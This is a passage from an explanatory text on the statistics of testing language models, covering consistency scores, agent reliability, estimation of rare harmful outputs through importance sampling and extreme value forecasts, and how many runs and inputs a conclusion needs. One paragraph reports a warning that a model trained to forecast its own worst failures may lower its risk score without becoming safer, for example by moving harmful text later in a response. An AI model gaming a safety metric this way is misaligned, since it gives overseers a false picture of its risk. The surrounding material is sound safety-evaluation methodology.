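pass@k and pass^k need a grader who can mark each output right or wrong. For a medical explanation or an essay, researchers often measure how much the outputs resemble each other instead. Shyr and colleagues, whose 912,000 medical outputs came up earlier, use two measures.

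The first compares meaning. A separate model turns each output into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent what the text is about. The similarity of two outputs is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. With R runs, whose embeddings are e_1 to e_R, the average over all pairs is

S = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ cos(e_r, e_s), summed over every pair r < s.

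For 100 runs, S is the average of 4,950 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then convert S to a scale from 0 to 1 by calculating (S + 1) / 2.

The second measure looks at the probabilities behind the text. Two runs may both produce "The diagnosis is meningitis", although in one the model strongly favoured meningitis and in the other it gave several diagnoses about the same chance. To detect this, the researchers calculate the entropy of the choice at each token,

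H = −Σ π(v) log₂ π(v),

where π(v) is the probability of token v among the 30 likeliest. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain, 1 when two are equally likely and about 4.9 when all 30 are. The score is 1 minus the average entropy divided by 4.9, so a model that was always torn between two tokens would get about 0.8. Shyr and colleagues call this internal repeatability, but it measures how undecided the model is at each step. A model that is equally undecided in every run gets a low score even though nothing changed between runs. The measure also works only with models that reveal their token probabilities.

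Dalla Pria and colleagues adapted the first measure for their questions about bird flu, using general-purpose embeddings instead of medical ones. GPT-5 averaged 0.932 for repeatability and 0.962 for reproducibility, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.968 and 0.966. The conversion to a 0-to-1 scale makes these figures look closer to perfect than they are. Two unrelated texts, with a cosine of 0, would score 0.5, and GPT-5's repeatability score of 0.932 corresponds to a cosine of 0.864.

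The embedding model partly determines how meaningful the differences between questions are. The researchers repeated the analysis with three other embedding models. The results from all four matched closely on which questions GPT-5 answered most repeatably, but only moderately for Gemini 3 Flash.

Highly similar answers can still be wrong, or disagree on the point that matters. Two long answers about whether a mother can pass H5N1 to a baby through breastfeeding may be nearly identical except that one says "can" and the other "cannot", and embeddings of the whole texts may barely differ. For both models, reproducibility was lowest on the question of whether H5N1 can pass from one person to another. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether the models changed their answer or only their choice of background information. The researchers didn't check any of the answers for accuracy, and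 they say consistency testing should go together with expert review.

Outputs can score as very similar even when they don't all follow the instruction, as a small test in *Consistency evaluation protocol* (Vaidya and Saini, 2026) shows. Vaidya and Saini asked one model five times to summarise each of 20 research abstracts in exactly three sentences. For one abstract, the five summaries had an average similarity of 0.918, but their length varied with a standard deviation of 1.2 sentences, so at least one must have broken the instruction. The summaries of another abstract were less similar, at 0.886, but all had the same number of sentences.

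The results from Shyr and colleagues are consistent with this. Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest of the three models, had the highest reproducibility of meaning. Its answers may have been similar because it had a narrower range of answers to draw on. The earlier finding of no link between consistency and accuracy comes only from ChatGPT-4 on exam questions, and it had one exception. When the prompt asked for reasoning from symptoms and signs, the model's correct answers were more consistent than its incorrect ones.

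Similarity scores are still useful for finding inputs whose outputs vary a lot, so that a person can read those first. When a question has a right answer, it is safer to extract the answer from each output, grade it and calculate pass^k.

### Agents

An agent takes many steps, so its runs can differ in whether they succeed, how they do the task and how much they cost. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that, given the same request and policy, approves a refund in three runs out of five and refuses it in two. Two customers in the same situation could then get different decisions by chance.

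The researchers, from Princeton University, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because those contained errors such as wrong reference answers. Each agent did every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. They also tried five rewordings of each task, simulated faults such as failed connections, and changed the format of the data.

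Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores the consistency of an agent's outcomes on each task as (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores over all the tasks. With five runs, a task's score is 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that always fails therefore gets the same score as one that always succeeds, so the score is meaningful only alongside the success rate. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80, while an agent that succeeds 50.3% of the time scores 0.55.

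An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, had a mistake in this formula. It gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five looked as erratic as one that succeeded half the time. The corrected figures are better to use, but they still slightly overstate the consistency of erratic agents, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2.

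With the corrected formula, outcome scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. The paper concludes that agents that can solve a task often don't solve it every time, and that overall reliability has improved only slightly in two years while accuracy has risen steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. The corrected scores are somewhat more favorable to the best agents than these conclusions suggest, since the four most accurate agents, which succeed 75% to 80% of the time, also have the four highest outcome scores.

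Agents were better at choosing the same kinds of action in each run than at taking them in the same order. They also handled simulated faults well but were more sensitive to rewording. The score for rewording was accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, and it ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. This ratio can hide failures on particular inputs. If rewording makes an agent fail five tasks it used to solve and solve five it used to fail, the ratio is still 1. Comparing the results task by task would reveal the changes.

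## Finding failures too rare to appear in a few runs

The exam described above ran each input six times, and the agent study ran each input five times. That is enough to expose an input that fails half the time, but an input that fails once in a hundred runs will usually pass every run. To find rarer failures, testers can do many more runs, choose the inputs that most need extra runs, or sample in a way that makes failures common and then correct for it.

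### The chance of missing a failure

As noted earlier, an input with failure probability p gets through N independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N, which is also the formula for pass^k. It gives the following chances of missing a failure:

| Failure probability p | 5 runs | 150 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 95% | 22% | almost 0 |
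| 0.1% | 99.5% | 86% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 98.5% | 37% |

Testers have usually seen no failures in N runs and want to know how large the failure probability p could still be. A common answer is the value of p that would give N runs only a 5% chance of producing no failures, found by solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. Statisticians use the name "rule of three" for the result that if N runs produce no failures, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence.

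After 150 clean runs, p could still be as high as 2%, and after 10,000 it could be as high as 0.03%. The approximation is poor below about 30 runs. For five clean runs it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%, which is still high.

To show that an input fails less than once in a million runs, a tester would need about three million clean runs on that one input. Doing this for a test set of 313 prompts would take nearly a billion runs. Spreading three million runs over a million different prompts, three each, would put an upper bound on the average failure rate across similar prompts, but any single prompt could still fail more than half the time.

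Rare failures can occur daily in a widely used AI system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, an average failure rate of one in a million would mean about 2,500 failures daily. A service with only a million messages a day would average one failure a day, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, that fails in thousands of test attempts and then works after a million attempts in real use.

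### More runs on the same prompts

Broadwater and Broadwater measured how many failures a short test misses. They ran 5,694 prompts five times each on two models. The prompts came from AIRBench, a safety benchmark that covers risks named in regulations and company policies. In a separate test, they ran each prompt another 150 times. A run failed if the grader, GPT-4o-mini, judged that the response was harmful or didn't properly refuse a harmful request.

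| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that failed only in the 150-run test | 790 | 214 |

The share of unsafe responses hardly moved, while the number of prompts seen to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Both results are expected. The share is an average over all responses, so more runs make it more precise without pushing it up or down. But every extra run gives a prompt with a small p another chance to fail. Five runs would have been enough for a developer to estimate how often the model gives unsafe responses, but a developer who wanted a list of prompts to fix would have missed half of those found for Qwen by stopping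 there.

The 790 prompts in the last row are hidden failures, meaning intermittent failures that didn't appear in the first few runs. They make up 16% of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen had passed five times out of five. The researchers used a temperature of 0.2, so a different set of prompts might fail at a higher temperature.

### Choosing which prompts to run again

Running all 4,923 of those prompts another 150 times takes about 740,000 runs. To avoid most of those runs, Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts would fail. They described each prompt by an embedding of its text and by 35 simple features, such as its length and how hard it is to read. They then trained a program on the five-run results to score each prompt by how likely it was to fail. To keep the test fair, they divided the prompts into five groups by subject and scored each group with a program trained only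 on the other four.

They then selected the highest-scoring tenth of the prompts that had not yet failed. Of these 493 prompts, 201 (40.8%) failed in the 150-run test, which is 2.54 times the 16% expected from a random choice. Testing this tenth would take about 74,000 runs and uncover a quarter of the hidden failures. For Gemma, the gain was smaller, at 1.87 times.

Much of the gain is possible without machine learning. Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five nearest prompts that had already failed gave a gain of 2.40 times for Qwen and 1.68 times for Gemma. On a small test set, a tester can easily do this by hand by rerunning the prompts most similar to each one that fails, even if they passed before. Prompt length was a poor guide, since ranking the longest prompts first helped with Gemma but did worse than chance with Qwen.

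A low score does not show that a prompt is safe, since three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures lay outside the top tenth. The researchers also tried many combinations of features and can't show that they chose the reported one before seeing the 150-run results, so the figure of 2.54 may be slightly too high.

### False alarms grow with the number of runs

More runs also give the grader more chances to be wrong. Suppose a model always responds safely to a prompt, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. Over five runs, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. Over 150 runs, it is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. A tester who ran each prompt 150 times and counted every prompt with at least one flag as a hidden failure would then report failures on most of the test set, even if every response was safe.

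This might explain Broadwater and Broadwater's result, because the grader did make mistakes. In the check against a human mentioned earlier, the grader flagged 90 of the 200 responses, and the human agreed with 73 of those. The human also found 23 failures among the 110 responses that the grader had passed. These figures don't give the error rate in the main test, because flagged responses made up a far larger share of the sample than of the full set.

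The main results provide a better check. If the grader had wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses to every prompt, about 78% of Gemma's prompts would have had a flag within 150 runs, but only 5% did. If the false-alarm rate was the same on every prompt, it could be at most about 0.035%. Such uniform errors therefore can't explain the hidden failures in Qwen's results unless the grader was much worse at judging Qwen.

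False alarms may not be evenly spread, though. A grader could repeatedly misjudge one kind of response, such as a factual answer on a sensitive subject, and almost never misjudge others. The prompts that led to those responses would look like hidden failures. Because those prompts would resemble one another, the ranking program could learn to find prompts whose responses the grader misjudges, and the same grader would then confirm the program's predictions.

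To catch the grader's false alarms, a person can read the flagged responses, starting with prompts that have only one or two flags in 150 runs. This is practical because only a small share of the responses need reading. Without this check, repeated runs can't measure failure rates below the grader's false-alarm rate. For example, testers can't establish a failure rate of one in 10,000 with a grader that raises a false alarm once in 1,000 responses.

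### Ten thousand runs per prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used fewer requests but ran each one many more times. They ran 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, 10,000 times each on five models at temperature 1, and also recorded one response to each at temperature 0.

| Model | Prompts with a harmful response, one run at temperature zero | Prompts with at least one in 10,000 runs at temperature 1 |
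|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of runs, so repetition may not account for the whole gap. But the researchers also kept a running count of the prompts that had drawn at least one harmful response at temperature 1, and it rose steadily with more runs for every model. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to fewer prompts than Qwen at first, but to more after about 1,000 runs. A buyer who compared the two models on a handful of runs would have picked the one that fails on more prompts in heavy use.

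With this many runs, the results are very sensitive to grader errors. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would give a perfectly safe prompt a 63% chance of at least one flag. Olmo's low figure suggests that the grader's false-alarm rate was lower than that on Olmo's responses, but the rate may have been higher on the other models' responses.

This study and Broadwater and Broadwater's both used small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. None of Angell and colleagues' models reasons at length before answering. These models' failure rates therefore don't carry over to the leading commercial models. The chance of missing a failure can still be calculated the same way, because it depends only on p and the number of runs.

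### Importance sampling

Most of those 10,000 runs were successes that added little information. Importance sampling, a long-established statistical method, avoids this waste. The tester draws outputs from a different source that fails often, then weights each failure to correct for how much more often that source produces it. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model.

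Let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes output x, and Q(x) the probability that the less safe version does. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. With k outputs x_1 to x_k from the less safe version, the estimate of p is

p̂ = (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × P(x_i) / Q(x_i).

The formula works because Q cancels. The less safe version writes a failing output x with probability Q(x), and each time it does, x adds P(x)/Q(x) to the sum. On average, x therefore adds Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = P(x) per sample, which is the probability that the original model writes it. The only requirement is that the less safe version can produce every failure that the original can.

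Suppose the original model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 runs, always with the same text, and the less safe version writes that text once in five runs. In 500 samples from the less safe version, the text will appear about 100 times. Each appearance has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the original model's failure rate. With 500 runs of the original model instead, the tester would see no failures 95% of the time and estimate zero. The rest of the time, the estimate would be at least 0.2%, which is twenty times the true rate.

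Angell and colleagues report that the method matched the results of 10,000 ordinary runs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and made-up facts, with the largest savings where failures were rarest. But the comparison with ordinary runs is weakest for the rarest failures. It left out prompts that never failed in 10,000 runs, and for a prompt that failed ten times, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, including one of five in a trillion, which ordinary runs can't confirm.

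Testers also need access to the model's internal workings to create the less safe version, and the probability of each output under both versions. Developers can use the method on their own models, and anyone can use it on an open-weight model, but customers who can only send prompts cannot.

### When the weights go wrong

Real failures usually take more than one form, and the less safe version may produce one form often and another almost never. Suppose the original model can fail on a prompt in two ways, A and B, each with probability 0.0001, so that p is 0.0002. The less safe version produces A in 20% of its outputs but B in only one in 100,000. In 500 samples, B will almost certainly not appear, and the estimate will be near 0.0001, half the true value. In about one of every 200 such attempts, B will appear, with a weight of 0.0001/0.00001 = 10, and the estimate will jump to about 2%,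 a hundred times too high. The estimates average out to the true value over many attempts, but nearly every one is too low, and the samples give no sign of this.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Their method trains a model to produce the rare event more often, while monitoring whether a few large weights have begun to dominate the estimate. They tested it on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. For the smaller of two models and events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That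 is too rough to compare two similar models, but it can separate a risk of one in a million from one in a billion. The models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates takes an enormous number of runs.

Liu and colleagues tested Angell and colleagues' method and got worse results than Angell's team had. They used three harmful prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 samples per estimate. Averaged over five attempts, the estimates were 31% too low, 44% too low and 129% too high. But the less safe version of the model in this test was barely less safe than the original. On the first prompt, 2.3% of its outputs were harmful, compared with 2.6% of the original's. Using it therefore offered almost no advantage, and 1,024 ordinary runs would typically have come within about 19% of the true rate. The test is better evidence that the method is easy to set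 up badly than of how well it performs when set up properly.

Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. It generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to compare the unfinished texts. When a few look like they may be heading for a failure, it makes extra copies of them and divides their weight among the copies. When many look harmless, it drops some and passes their weight to those that remain. For example, if 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.01 and two look suspicious, replacing those two with 50 copies in total gives each copy a weight of 0.0004. If one copy ends in a failure, it adds 0.0004 to the estimate, compared with 0.01 for a failure in ordinary sampling.

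On the three harmful prompts, the best version of this method had errors of 14% to 26%. The researchers also tested a much rarer event, with a probability of about one in 80,000, on a tiny story-writing model. Angell and colleagues' method estimated zero in 11% of attempts, and the new method did so in 3% to 9% with its better settings. The average estimates from both methods were reasonable, but they can't be ranked because the reference value could easily be off by a quarter. It came from a million ordinary runs containing only about 13 failures.

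The new method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. When the researchers widened the definition and reused the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because its samples had concentrated on the original kind of failure. The new method's estimate was within about 2% of the correct figure with most settings. Safety policies change often, so reusing old samples this way could save developers from repeating large tests.

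### From tested prompts to new ones

A precise estimate of the failure probability p for one prompt may not hold even for a close paraphrase. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not meant to trick the model under test, but they often changed the estimated failure probability by several orders of magnitude. They then did 100 ordinary runs on a sample of 100 requests, using the original wording and the wording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

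Developers therefore need the distribution of p over the prompts that users will send. Wu and Hilton (2025) studied a simple form of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often random inputs would lead a small model to pick one particular token when the model always picks the most likely token. Importance sampling over inputs did better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

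In the same setting, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the best method depends on whether underestimates are treated as worse than overestimates. Searching for inputs that cause failures often found none, giving an estimate of zero. A method based on internal scores avoided this but tended to estimate too high. It performed best when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, while their own, less biased method usually performed best when errors in both directions counted equally. An auditor checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably choose the method based on internal scores, and a team that has to investigate every alarm might choose the less biased one.

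For whole responses, Angell and colleagues use the formula for missed failures again, with prompts in place of runs. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a failure probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

For instance, if 1% of prompts fail more than one time in ten, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The researchers estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the results for the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the random split put rewordings of the same request on both sides. The formula also can't predict failure rates above the highest one already measured, because if no tested prompt exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any number of new prompts.

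### Forecasting the worst prompt

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it to prompts. They convert each prompt's failure probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out the very small values. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For many distributions, the theory leads to a straight line among the highest scores:

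log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to rarer prompts. In terms of p, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, so the forecast continues as follows:

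| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

After only the first thousand prompts, a tester would probably have seen no failures but would have reason to expect one by the hundred-thousandth.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. To reduce computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of running the prompts repeatedly. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, that figure was 72% and the average error was about fiftyfold, so the forecasts that missed must have missed badly. About a third of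 the forecasts were too low, which understates the risk. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

In a smaller experiment that did use repeated runs, they sampled 10,000 prompts 100 to 500 times each and counted responses that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. They also found that many small probabilities can add up to a large risk. If 10,000 users each send a prompt with a 0.01% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

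*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out the two assumptions the forecast depends on. The scores must stay close to a straight line up to the size of the deployment, and the test set must include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Drawing test prompts at random from real traffic doesn't guarantee the second. If one prompt in 100 million belongs to a dangerous kind, a test set of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion messages will contain about 100. The line then reflects only ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low.

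Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high. One likely reason is that a model following the same instructions wrote all their prompts for each substance, so the prompts varied less than those of real users. Attackers make the problem worse because they change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

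Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large pretend deployment, and adjust the model until its results on the test set predict its worst results in the pretend deployment. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three while barely changing the model. They warn that a model trained this way may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by moving the harmful part later in its response. They recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

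## How many runs and inputs a conclusion needs

Most published tests report an average score over many inputs, often with a claim that one system beats another. The average is uncertain because the tester could have picked other inputs and because each run involves chance. Extra runs on the same inputs reduce only the uncertainty from chance in the runs. Testers therefore need to know how much of the variation comes from each source before they decide whether to add runs or inputs.

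### Variation between inputs and within them

The between-input variance, σ_b², measures how much the failure probability p differs between inputs. The within-input variance, σ_w², measures how much results on the same input vary from run to run. For a pass-or-fail test, σ_w² is the average of p(1 − p) over the inputs. In set A from earlier, where one input always failed, all the variance (0.09) is between inputs. In set B, where every input failed one run in ten, all of it is within inputs.

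Suppose a tester runs each of n inputs K times. If the inputs are a random sample from a wider population, the standard error of the average score (its typical distance from the true value) is

SE = √[(σ_b² + σ_w²/K) / n].

If the tester cares only about these n inputs, the differences between them add no error, and the formula becomes

SE = √[σ_w² / (nK)].

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. Take 200 inputs with a between-input variance of 0.10 and a within-input variance of 0.06, which would fit a system that scores 80%:

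| Runs per input | Standard error, wider population | Standard error, these 200 inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 2.4 points | 1.0 point |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Unlimited | 2.2 points | 0 |

Running each of the 200 inputs ten times cuts the error by two-thirds for a tester interested only in those inputs, but it barely helps one who wants to know about the wider population of inputs. The second tester would do better to run 2,000 different inputs once each, which would bring the error down to 0.9 points.

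Estimating the two variances takes at least two runs per input, because a single failure could be due to a hard input or to chance. If an input fails in a share f of its K runs, K/(K − 1) × f(1 − f) estimates its run-to-run variance, and the average of these estimates over all inputs estimates σ_w². The variance of f across inputs, minus σ_w²/K, estimates σ_b².

The formulas also assume that the inputs are unrelated. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics problems made from templates. The standard error was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. Survey statisticians allow for related inputs by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of inputs from each source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Here ρ was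 about 0.74, so the multiplier is 7.7, and the 100 related problems gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. The measured variance increased by even more, because 100 templates were a large share of the 250 available, which made the score from those templates unusually precise. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random.

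### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes between two kinds of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of questions like them. A developer checking whether an update has broken any of 200 standard test cases needs benchmark accuracy, while a buyer who wants to know how the system will handle next month's questions needs generalized accuracy.

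Testers often calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, this is valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy across similar questions) but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions). Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the data can't show a difference across similar questions.

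The report also demonstrates an alternative, the generalized linear mixed model. A simple version is

log[s / (1 − s)] = a + d,

where s is the probability of a correct answer, a is the ability of the AI model and d is the easiness of the question. The statistician treats each d as a random draw from a population of questions. In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, this gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The gain depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of d, which testers should check against the data.

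Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Results on the table questions varied less from run to run but more from question to question. The logic score would therefore gain more precision from extra runs, and the table score from extra questions.

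### Small samples

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version of these models for tests with fewer than 20 results. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, where a single run of an agent can be expensive. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values before the test, and updates it with the results. HiBayES also uses partial pooling, which moves the estimate for each group of tasks towards the overall average, especially when the group has few results. If an agent solves all three of its security tasks but 60% of 200 other tasks, the estimate for security falls between 60% and 100%.

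The researchers tested the method on agents that ran each of the 165 GAIA tasks ten times. Agents solved most tasks either every time or never. A standard binomial model fitted these results poorly, so the researchers used a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success probability.

On four larger benchmarks, HiBayES and ordinary t-tests found similar differences between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the choice of method matters most when data are scarce or unevenly spread. The HiBayES paper also treats two models as equivalent if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is unsafe when data are scarce. A model tested on five tasks might have an interval from 20% to 90%, which would contain the intervals of many better and worse models. It is safer to decide beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant, then check whether the whole interval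 for the difference falls within that limit.

### How much repeated running can buy

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the variance between runs and between problems for 16 models writing programs. Each model attempted 99 recent problems from the practice site LeetCode five times under each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3 where the model allowed it. LeetCode's software graded the programs. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on 80% of the problems, so most of the variance was between problems.

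If the problems are a sample from a wider population, repeating runs can reduce the variance of the score by a factor of at most 1 + σ_w²/σ_b². The median of this factor across 14 models was 1.34, so for a typical model, repetition could narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%. The limit was 23% for the model with the most run-to-run variation, and it is 21% in the worked example above.

Confidence intervals from repeated runs can also be badly wrong if the analyst treats five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results. For GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6% of its runs, this mistake gives a 95% interval 8.6 percentage points wide. The correct width is 18.2 points if the conclusion is about similar problems in general, and 4.1 points if it is only about these 99. When the researchers correctly treated the problems as a sample and compared neighbouring models in the ranking, they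 couldn't tell the two models apart in 12 of the 15 pairs.

More runs still make sense when new inputs are expensive. Suppose each new input costs c_p to write and check, and each run costs c_g. A budget B then pays for n = B / (c_p + K c_g) inputs. Putting this into the formula for a wider population gives the lowest error when

K = √[(σ_w² × c_p) / (σ_b² × c_g)].

In the worked example, if a new input uses as much of the budget as 100 runs, the best number of runs per input is √60, or about eight. On the LeetCode problems, five runs per problem were best if a new problem used about as much of the budget as 88 runs. The researchers recommend starting with two or three runs per problem to roughly estimate both variances, then spending most of the remaining budget on more problems.

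These figures come from one benchmark at one fairly low temperature. The within-input variance would be close to zero at temperature zero, and larger on problems that models solve about half the time. The advice also applies to measuring average scores, not to finding rare failures.

### Gauge studies, with graders as instruments

A score can also depend on the prompt, the grader and the server. Factories have a standard test for a similar problem, the gauge repeatability and reproducibility study. In a small study, two operators might each measure the same ten parts twice. Analysis of variance then estimates how much of the variation in the 40 measurements comes from differences between parts, differences between operators (reproducibility), disagreements between operators about particular parts, and differences between repeat measurements by the same operator (repeatability). Engineers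 often divide the total spread due to measurement by the tolerance, the range of sizes the product allows. A ratio below 0.1 is generally good enough, while a ratio above 0.3 suggests that inspectors using the gauge will pass bad parts or reject good ones.

For an AI test, the inputs take the place of the parts, and the prompts, graders and servers take the place of the operators and instruments. The tester runs every combination, or as many as the budget allows. If J graders mark K runs on each of n inputs, the squared standard error for a wider population of inputs and graders is

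SE² = σ_b²/n + σ_g²/J + σ_bg²/(nJ) + σ_w²/(nJK).

Here σ_g² is the variance between graders' average marks, σ_bg² is the variance from graders disagreeing about particular inputs, and σ_w² now includes any variation between the same grader's repeated marks. Adding inputs doesn't reduce σ_g²/J, so if graders' averages typically differ by 3 points, a test with a single grader has an error of at least 3 points, even with a million inputs.

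Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, did this for 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences between three AI graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the grading prompt for less than 0.5%. Messing calculated that three graders with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one grader with one prompt. Using five prompts and eight repeats of every combination would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no AI grader, about 80% of the variance came from the questions. Since the largest source differs so much between tests, Messing recommends a small pilot study before the main test. (Three graders give only a rough idea of how much graders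 in general differ.)

Repeating one combination of prompt and model can't show how much the results would change with a different prompt or model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) reports simulated ratings from 12 such combinations. Each combination gave almost the same ratings in all five runs, with agreement scores between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But the average rating ranged from 2.47 to 3.04 depending on the prompt.

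Testers can also compare the variation between repeated runs with the smallest difference they need to detect, much as engineers compare measurement variation with a tolerance. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, an AI grader marked the same sample of responses ten times. The resulting intervals were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

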